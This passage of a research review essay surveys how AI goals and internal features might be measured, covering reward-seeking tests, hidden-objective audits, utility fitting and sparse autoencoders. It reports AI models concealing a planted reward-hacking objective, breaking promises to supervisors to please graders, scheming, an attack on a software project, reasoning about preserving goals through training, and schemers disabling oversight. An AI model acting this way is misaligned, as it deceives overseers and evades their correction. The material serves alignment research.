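An agent's goal can be ambiguous even when the agent is perfectly competent. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and gets a reward for touching a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

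Let $R_{\text{coin}}$ pay 1 for touching the coin and $R_{\text{right}}$ pay 1 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels both pay out together, so any run is equally likely under either goal. If $D$ is the record of those runs, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid D)}{P(\text{right} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{coin})}{P(D \mid \text{right})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

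If the coin is always at the right end of the level, even a hundred thousand levels don't change the odds between two possible goals, getting the coin and going right. A few levels with the coin elsewhere can show which goal the agent has. Suppose an agent whose goal is the coin would run past it 5% of the time, and an agent whose goal is to go right would do so 95% of the time. Three runs past the coin then favor "right" by $19^3$, or about 6,900 to 1.

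The developers wrote the training reward, but they couldn't tell from it which goal the agent had learned. The modified levels don't fully determine the goal either, since "reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" would predict the same behavior until someone built a level that loops back. In practice, each test of a goal starts with two rival descriptions and a situation where they predict different actions.

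### How goal-directed is a policy?

One can also ask whether an agent is worth describing in terms of goals at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system insofar as doing so helps us predict it. They ask how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by assuming that it acts at random:

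$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model agent that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". "Maximum entropy" means that $\pi_\beta$ is as random as it can be for a given level of success, so this adds no assumptions about the agent beyond the goal and how well the agent pursues it.

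In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. For a single choice like this, the model agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, and at $\beta = \ln 2$ it also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19 .$$

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so would a mouse that always ran away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance, which amounts to assuming that agents want what they tend to get.

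In tests on a small grid with a cliff, scores on the measure fell as the policies became more random. They also fell when the goal grew from one square to four, because reaching any of four squares is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal than reaching one particular square. But when the algorithm could choose the utility function instead of being given one, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal square and "reach that square" predicted its moves better than the goal it was trained for. The goal that best predicts an agent's behavior can therefore be narrower than the one it was trained for.

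Whether goals can usefully describe a language model depends on which outcomes one measures. If utility can depend on actions, one can always choose a utility function that rewards a policy for whatever it does, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. The outcome has to lie outside the text, such as a booked flight or a repaired program, and the researcher must be able to try other policies in the same environment.

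*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by MacDermott's co-author Everitt and other researchers, took a more practical approach. The researchers gave models a goal in the prompt and measured how fully they used their abilities to pursue it. Subtasks, such as measuring or stacking blocks, showed what each model could do. The researchers then compared its result on the whole task with what those abilities should have made possible. This comparison separates lack of effort from lack of skill, which an ordinary task score cannot do. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect. However, the method measures how a model pursues a goal that someone gave it. It does not show what the model pursues otherwise, which is the more worrying question.

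### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals of the models' own in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described pairs of outcomes, asked models many times which they preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

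where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better, with fewer contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued human lives differently depending on the person's country, with American lives among the least valuable. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

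In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned whether such preferences are stable. They argued that language models' survey answers change with formatting details that shouldn't matter, and that a model forced to choose can appear to have a preference when it would express none if given a neutral option. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels the effect of order on the result, but it also hides that effect, making a model that always picks the first option look exactly indifferent.

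Even if the answers were stable, their consistency would be weak evidence of a goal. A model could answer consistently because it learned consistent opinions from its training text, without those opinions affecting what it does as an agent. For instance, a utility function fitted to what Claude Mythos 5 said about harm would have given a low value to the attack it made on the software project.

*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes "inverse constitution learning", which would reconstruct a model's implicit principles in words from its behavior, its explanations and traces of its internal computation. Written principles are easier to read than a table of utilities, but several sets of principles may still fit the same behavior equally well.

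### A goal planted on purpose

Nobody knows a deployed model's true goals, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by building a model with a goal they had chosen. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during post-training, by exploiting their flaws.

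They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases, and finally to conceal its objective when questioned. The model also acted on the other five, which it had seen only in the documents. The goal "do whatever reward models rate highly" predicts this result, but a list of the 47 trained habits would not have.

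Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective, using a mixture of methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

Several teams independently arrived at the same description, which is encouraging for using goals as the unit. But the task was in one way easier than a real audit, because the training data contained documents about reward-model biases, which gave a strong clue to any team that found them. A goal that arose by accident might have no such documents behind it. Researchers have since used the model to test other tools, including natural language autoencoders.

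### Pleasing the grader without being taught to

Reinforcement learning might produce a similar goal by itself. A grader, the automated process that scores a model's work in training, usually rewards what users want, so a model that pursues the grader's approval will usually act the same way as one that pursues what users want. In CoinRun, moving the coin separated two goals that had coincided in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate these two.

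Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts to make them believe that the grader and the users want different things. They didn't state this in the prompt because capable models tend to recognize that as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, recognized the test and then wrote the code that users would prefer. One copy of a model learned from the documents that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and that users prefer explicit loops, while another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party likes, never how AI models respond, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

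Let $r_1$ be how often the model writes in a given style when it believes that the grader wants that style and the other party does not, and let $r_2$ be how often it does so when it believes the reverse. The measure is the gap between the two in log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln \frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

A positive number means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The comparison needs both parties because teaching the model what one party prefers can change its beliefs about what the other prefers. In an early experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favors comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law and began writing comprehensions.

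To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's lean toward the grader. If they are wrong, the method exaggerates reward-seeking.

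They then applied it to four checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's pull grew during training relative to that of every other party, while the balance among the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

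The most informative experiment tested honesty instead of code style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each condition, the documents assigned the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The last column is calculated from the two percentages.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
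|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. A behavioral evaluation would have described that model as usually breaking its promises. The experiment showed that it would mostly keep them if it believed the grader cared, even against the stated wishes of the company's leadership. Predictions like this make goals attractive, and this one rests on a causal test, since the researchers changed a belief and the model's behavior changed as a result. A test about falsifying logs gave a similar pattern.

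Training models to cheat on coding tests had a related effect. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and only on the kinds of input they tested. Their measure also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The two models may act alike during training but differently when nobody is grading them.

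Predicting a model's behavior requires knowing both its goal and its beliefs about the situation. OpenAI points out that a model may correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. It would then comply with a dangerous request while trying to look safe, so a mistaken belief can look just like a different goal.

Apollo Research described a possible case of a model protecting its goals in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). In its reasoning, GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, unprompted, how its actions in training would affect later models. It appeared to be trying to preserve goals that it thought its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that a model could preserve bad goals in the same way. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* likewise notes that some models take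 future checkpoints into account and describe them as later versions of themselves. Occasional remarks like these are weak evidence of a lasting goal. The evidence would be stronger if changing the model's beliefs about the effects of training also changed its behavior.

### Cognitive patterns instead of goals

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the current vocabulary for language models is holding back alignment research. He suggests that a better vocabulary would match how training shapes a model, and proposes "cognitive patterns". The term comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Particular contexts can activate these patterns. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach out whenever it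 detects trash in the middle of its view, without having the goal of a clean room.

In this account, reinforcement learning strengthens whichever patterns lead to rewarded actions. One could define a pattern's influence in a given context as how much the model's choices change when researchers disable it:

$$\text{influence} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{disabled}}(\cdot \mid s)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

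where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The definition has a causal test built in, which neither a reward function nor a utility fitted to survey answers has. It does require finding the pattern inside the model first, and it isn't clear that zeroing some weights removes anything as meaningful as a pattern.

A goal is a special case of a pattern. An "X-seeker" is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to X. The behavioral selection model identifies three kinds of AI that training would favor equally. Some seek reward or something close to it. Schemers seek influence after training to pursue some long-term end, so they perform well during training. "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together happen to earn full reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*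 stresses that all three would behave alike in training, cheating wherever cheating was rewarded. After training, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge might keep writing flattering code reviews.

The approach is most useful when behavior seems too inconsistent across contexts for a single goal to describe. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions an experimental model that cares about cheating its tests when it writes code but behaves well in chat, which can be described as two patterns with different triggers. One reason to expect a limit to this inconsistency is that varied training should favor a general drive, such as seeking reward, because it can already handle each new kind of problem when a narrow habit cannot.

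But cognitive patterns are underdetermined too, like goals. In CoinRun, "move right when the way is clear" and "move toward the coin" lead to the same rewarded actions, so reward alone strengthens them equally. To tell them apart, researchers would have to disable whatever detects the coin and see whether the agent still runs right. According to a footnote to the behavioral selection model, its notion of motivation can also describe any behavior, by treating an AI as seeking, in each context, exactly the action it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann did the same when they defined a reward function that rewards an agent for following its own policy. The footnote presents this flexibility as an advantage, because it puts goals and habits in one framework. But it also means that a description in terms of patterns is informative only if it predicts something new or still holds when researchers intervene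 inside the model.

The model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when the AI reflects on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says this reflection might turn out to be the main cause of those motives. The model also works poorly if chance events early in training have a large effect on the AI's final motives. For example, if graders catch an AI cheating a few times at the start, it may never try a subtler method that would have been rewarded. Its final motives would then depend on that history as well as on what training rewards.

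### Style, error and shifting aims

Much of what an agent does serves no particular goal. Højmark and colleagues chose quotation marks as one of their test features because single and double quotes do the same thing in Python. A model's ordinary preference between them is a habit, and knowing that its goal is to finish the program doesn't help predict which it will use. The same is mostly true of the tone of its messages and the names it gives to variables. Describing such a habit as a goal ("its goal is to use double quotes") only restates the habit.

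Goals also describe what an agent attempts, not how well it does it. An agent that wants to book an earlier flight but misreads the timetable may book a later one. An observer couldn't distinguish it from an agent that wants later flights, or one that doesn't care. Analysts usually settle this by looking at other runs. But if the agent keeps making the same mistake, such as misreading times after midnight, its goal remains ambiguous until someone tests its skill separately, as Everitt and colleagues did.

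An agent may also know about a consequence without taking it into account. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes whether a model can explain what would happen from whether that knowledge affects its choice when it acts. Mythos 5 could explain that its attack would hurt someone. Perhaps its drive to finish the exercise outweighed the harm, in which case it should hold back when the harm is large enough. Or perhaps the harm played hardly any part in its decision, in which case a greater harm might not change its choice.

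Some behavior may have no stable aim. Claude 3 Opus rarely schemed in general, but it schemed for the sake of animal welfare in certain situations involving animals, and for the sake of long-term harmlessness in certain others. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, it may have cared about both throughout, or its aims may have depended on the context. If they did, an analyst would need to know which context triggers which aim, and with enough triggers, the list of goals would be as long as a list of the behaviors themselves.

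## Can learned features be the unit?

People came up with categories like "refusal", "translation" and "sycophancy" without looking inside a language model, and a model may not divide things up the same way. Many researchers have hoped to find the model's own categories instead by identifying its features, the properties of a text that it represents internally. A full list of features would be a global explanation that nobody had to design in advance, and it might include properties that nobody would have thought to look for. The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

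### Splitting an activation into parts

SAEs are based on a hypothesis called superposition. One layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, produces 2,304 numbers for each token, but the model presumably represents far more than 2,304 properties of text. It could do this by using a different direction for each property. The directions would not all be quite at right angles, but they would rarely interfere because only a few properties are present at a time. Each activation would then be a sum of a few directions from a long list.

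An SAE tries to recover that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f + b^{\text{dec}} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

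Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The number $f_i$ shows how active latent $i$ is, and $d_i$ (column $i$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$) is the direction it adds to the total. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i ,$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so that most latents are zero on any given token. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest entries of $f$.

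This loss measures only how accurately the dictionary reconstructs activations and how few entries it uses, not whether the entries mean anything. Researchers hope that a dictionary that does well on both will turn out to consist of the model's real features, and most of the debate about SAEs is about whether it does.

### How a latent gets its label

A newly trained latent is identified only by a number. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure for naming one. They collected up to 15 passages on which the latent was most active and asked a language model for a short description, such as "math expressions". Another copy of the model then received the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and guessed which ones did. The share of correct guesses is the latent's interpretability score, and random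 guessing would score about 0.5.

This tests predictions of the latent's activity, not of the model's behavior. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the latent's activity and observe the output. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and the model then kept mentioning the bridge.

### Is there one right dictionary?

If features are to replace classes, it matters whether there is a single correct list of them. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Some researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

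One reason to doubt that learned features can be the unit was already known. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a latent from the smaller one often splits into several. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. This could be harmless if the larger SAE only adds detail, as a map of counties does to a map of states. Leask and colleagues tested whether that is all larger SAEs do.

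One of Leask and colleagues' methods, "stitching", moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer. If adding a latent makes the smaller SAE's reconstructions more accurate, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes them less accurate, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstructions now include it twice. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used cosine similarity to predict which latents would help. Latents whose direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE usually did.

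By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smallest SAE's average error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other tokens. That increase was twice as large as the increase in the SAE that had the latent. The smallest SAE was therefore incomplete, and the next three sizes up also lacked information that a larger one had.

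Using a bigger dictionary to fix this can create a different problem, because a larger SAE may learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and shape, could describe any colored shape with two active at a time. A larger SAE might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, the six-latent dictionary reconstructs a blue square as $1 \cdot d_{\text{blue}} + 1 \cdot d_{\text{square}}$, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 reaches the same point with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the lower penalty makes training favor the nine combinations, even though the network has only six features.

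Leask and colleagues tested whether real SAEs do this by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in the dictionary of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them, on average, to rebuild each direction. The parts of the latent for Albert Einstein included entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and, oddly, Californian cities. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

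So small dictionaries miss information and large ones contain combinations, and there may be no size in between that avoids both problems. The evidence for combinations is weaker than the evidence for missing information. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions it was rebuilding, so the parts left out much of "Einstein". Even if an analyst can split a direction, the model may not treat it as a combination, because later layers might respond to "Einstein" as a whole. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models and no very large SAEs, and they don't rule out that another method could find canonical units.

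Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, even when their dictionaries are the same size. SAEs therefore do poorly on the test of uniqueness. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

### Would random directions do as well?

A dictionary can be useful without being unique, but its entries should at least correspond to something in the model. Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare them with, so in February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations. They made each activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 made-up directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each one exactly 3,200 latents and the right sparsity.

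When some directions were much more common than others, as one would expect in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, a version called TopK that always keeps the $k$ largest entries, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were common ones, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a global explanation to find rare but dangerous behavior. The failure also depends on the SAE's design. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another version recovered 3 of the 3,200.

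On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second did the same with the encoder's. The third and mildest let the decoder's directions move, but only while their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at least 0.8. If the usual quality measures detect real features, all three versions should score much worse than an ordinary SAE. The table shows the comparison that Korznikov and colleagues emphasize.

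| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, researchers change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan. Its answer for the language spoken in Paris should still be French.

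The results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because the mildest version isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its own length, and its encoder is unconstrained. The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. They explained about 60% of the variance, and when researchers froze the encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Still, a score of 0.90 means much less when a partly random dictionary gets 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

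### Latents that miss their own concept

A high interpretability score also doesn't show how often a latent fails to activate when it should. A latent that activates only on harmful requests can seem correctly labeled "harmful requests" even if it misses half of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones, without describing the latent. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

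Tian and colleagues tested an SAE with a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. Human raters who did not know where the passages came from judged 79% of those that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

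That means about 6% of well-labeled latents miss at least half of their concept. This seems tolerable, but only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents that Tian and colleagues sampled passed their filters, which removed rare latents and those that didn't respond reliably to short excerpts. The removed latents could be worse. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific latent is active in place of a more general one. For example, a latent for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because a separate algebra latent is active instead. Someone who used the "mathematics" latent to count mathematical conversations would then miss the ones about algebra, and couldn't tell this from the label.

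### The most active latents

Most evaluations weight all latents equally, although a few account for much of the activity. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026), Zhang and Wang argued that a dictionary is fit for explanation only if its latents match concepts one to one, no concept is missing, no latent is idle, and few latents are active at once. They tested more than 600 SAEs and paid special attention to each latent's "dominance", its average share of the total activity.

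To check labels, Zhang and Wang asked a language model to use a latent's description to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. This is harder than saying whether the latent is active at all, and guessing gives the right order one time in six. The model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the others. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not clearly show it. Overall accuracy matters more for explanation, since even for the less dominant latents, the model used the descriptions and still got the order wrong more than a third of the time.

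Dominant latents also had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some near-duplicates show a fault that Zhang and Wang call sharding, in which several latents add almost the same direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, and only 7 times together. Yet adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word, "aim", in most of the 18 prompts tested. An analyst who relied on the labels would list these latents as two features, even though they have roughly the same effect on the model's output.

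### Finding harmful requests

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect user requests with harmful intent, including those disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. A probe that uses the whole activation can pick up accidental properties of its training data, so they expected a detector built from a few meaningful latents to work better on new jailbreaks.

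An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

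Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe found a useful mixture and the SAE made no error. Or perhaps the model has the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. Either way, the SAE had no adequate single feature for a property that matters a great deal to people. This result and similar ones from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

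Marks, one of the researchers who had planted a hidden goal in a model and challenged teams to find it, objected that this experiment tests whether detectors work better on new data when they rely on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs break activations down completely. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is, so even a perfect SAE might not give better detectors than an ordinary probe. The objection seems right about completeness, but it is a weaker defense of features as a unit of explanation, because an explanation in terms of features is useful only if people can find the properties they care about among them.

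SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. When they looked at which latents best separated harmful from harmless examples, one of those latents seemed to detect question marks. They realized that only their harmless examples contained questions, and they corrected the data. The SAE had helped them find something nobody had named, as supporters of SAEs had hoped. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws about as well with simpler methods.

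### From tokens to whole replies

An SAE describes one token at a time, while people usually ask about a whole reply or conversation. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations to interpret. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAEs often recover only token-specific, noisy or highly local concepts, so many of these activations are of little interest.

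As a simple remedy, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. They reported this in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. In the example above, the reply would then have 100 active latents instead of 50,000. Earlier work on persona vectors, which also come from activations averaged over a response, had suggested that such averages preserve abstract properties.

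In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about arithmetic, digits and number systems. The most active latent of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what a reader of the reply would want to know.

Der and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two kinds of SAE. When it had to pick out a turn from a set of ten using only the latents, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones. But when asked which latents described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. These results are compatible because ordinary latents often reveal particular words in the turn, which help identify it, but a behavior such as refusal can be expressed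 in many different words.

A judge's preference is weak evidence that a description is correct, and neither comparison tests whether changing a turn-averaged latent would change the reply. Averaging also discards token order and dilutes anything brief. A false sentence of 20 tokens might be the only one that matters in a 1,000-token reply, but it gets only 2% of the weight in the average.

### Going back to neurons

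Some researchers think the field gave up too soon on units that the model already has, such as neurons. A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes between its inputs and its outputs. Early researchers tried to explain networks neuron by neuron, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model was active on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation, and SAEs were a response to it.

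Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a misreading. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several. Superposition would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated things. The finer categories in larger models resemble the splitting of latents in larger SAEs, except that the level of detail comes from the model rather than an analyst's choice of dictionary size.

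Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons' "poles" (the positive or negative ends of their range) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. These counts depend on a judgement about which jobs are related. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy" and during training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which could count as one job or three. Cammarata calls the estimates preliminary and the whole argument a working hypothesis.

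*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Goodfire published in November, tested neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron studied. Given the description, a language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

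That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A neuron described as responding to Colorado might also respond to Utah, and comparing text about Colorado with random text would not reveal this. In a harder and more convincing test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The experiment tests the descriptions for causal effect as well as prediction, at least where the neuron is strongly active.

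Neurons also do better than SAE latents on uniqueness, because the architecture fixes the list of neurons and everyone who studies the model gets the same one. Tokens have the same advantage but made poor units for other reasons. These studies don't show whether neurons are the right size for explaining a reply or an agent's plan.

### Who did what to whom

A sum of features has trouble with order. If the activation for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation, but language models can easily tell the two apart. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest that models combine each item, the "filler", with its position, the "role":

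$$e = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role, while $W$ and $b$ convert the result into an activation. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose "cats" is $(1, 2)$, "dogs" is $(3, 1)$, the subject role is $(1, 0)$ and the object role is $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, adding the words gives $(4, 3)$ in either order, but the products give different results:

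$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the activations of seven language models and found that it closely matched how the models store, at a period, the list or sentence before it. Then, in one model, GPT-OSS-20b, they replaced the activations for the problem at every layer with the formula's output on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The model's accuracy on each task stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the original.

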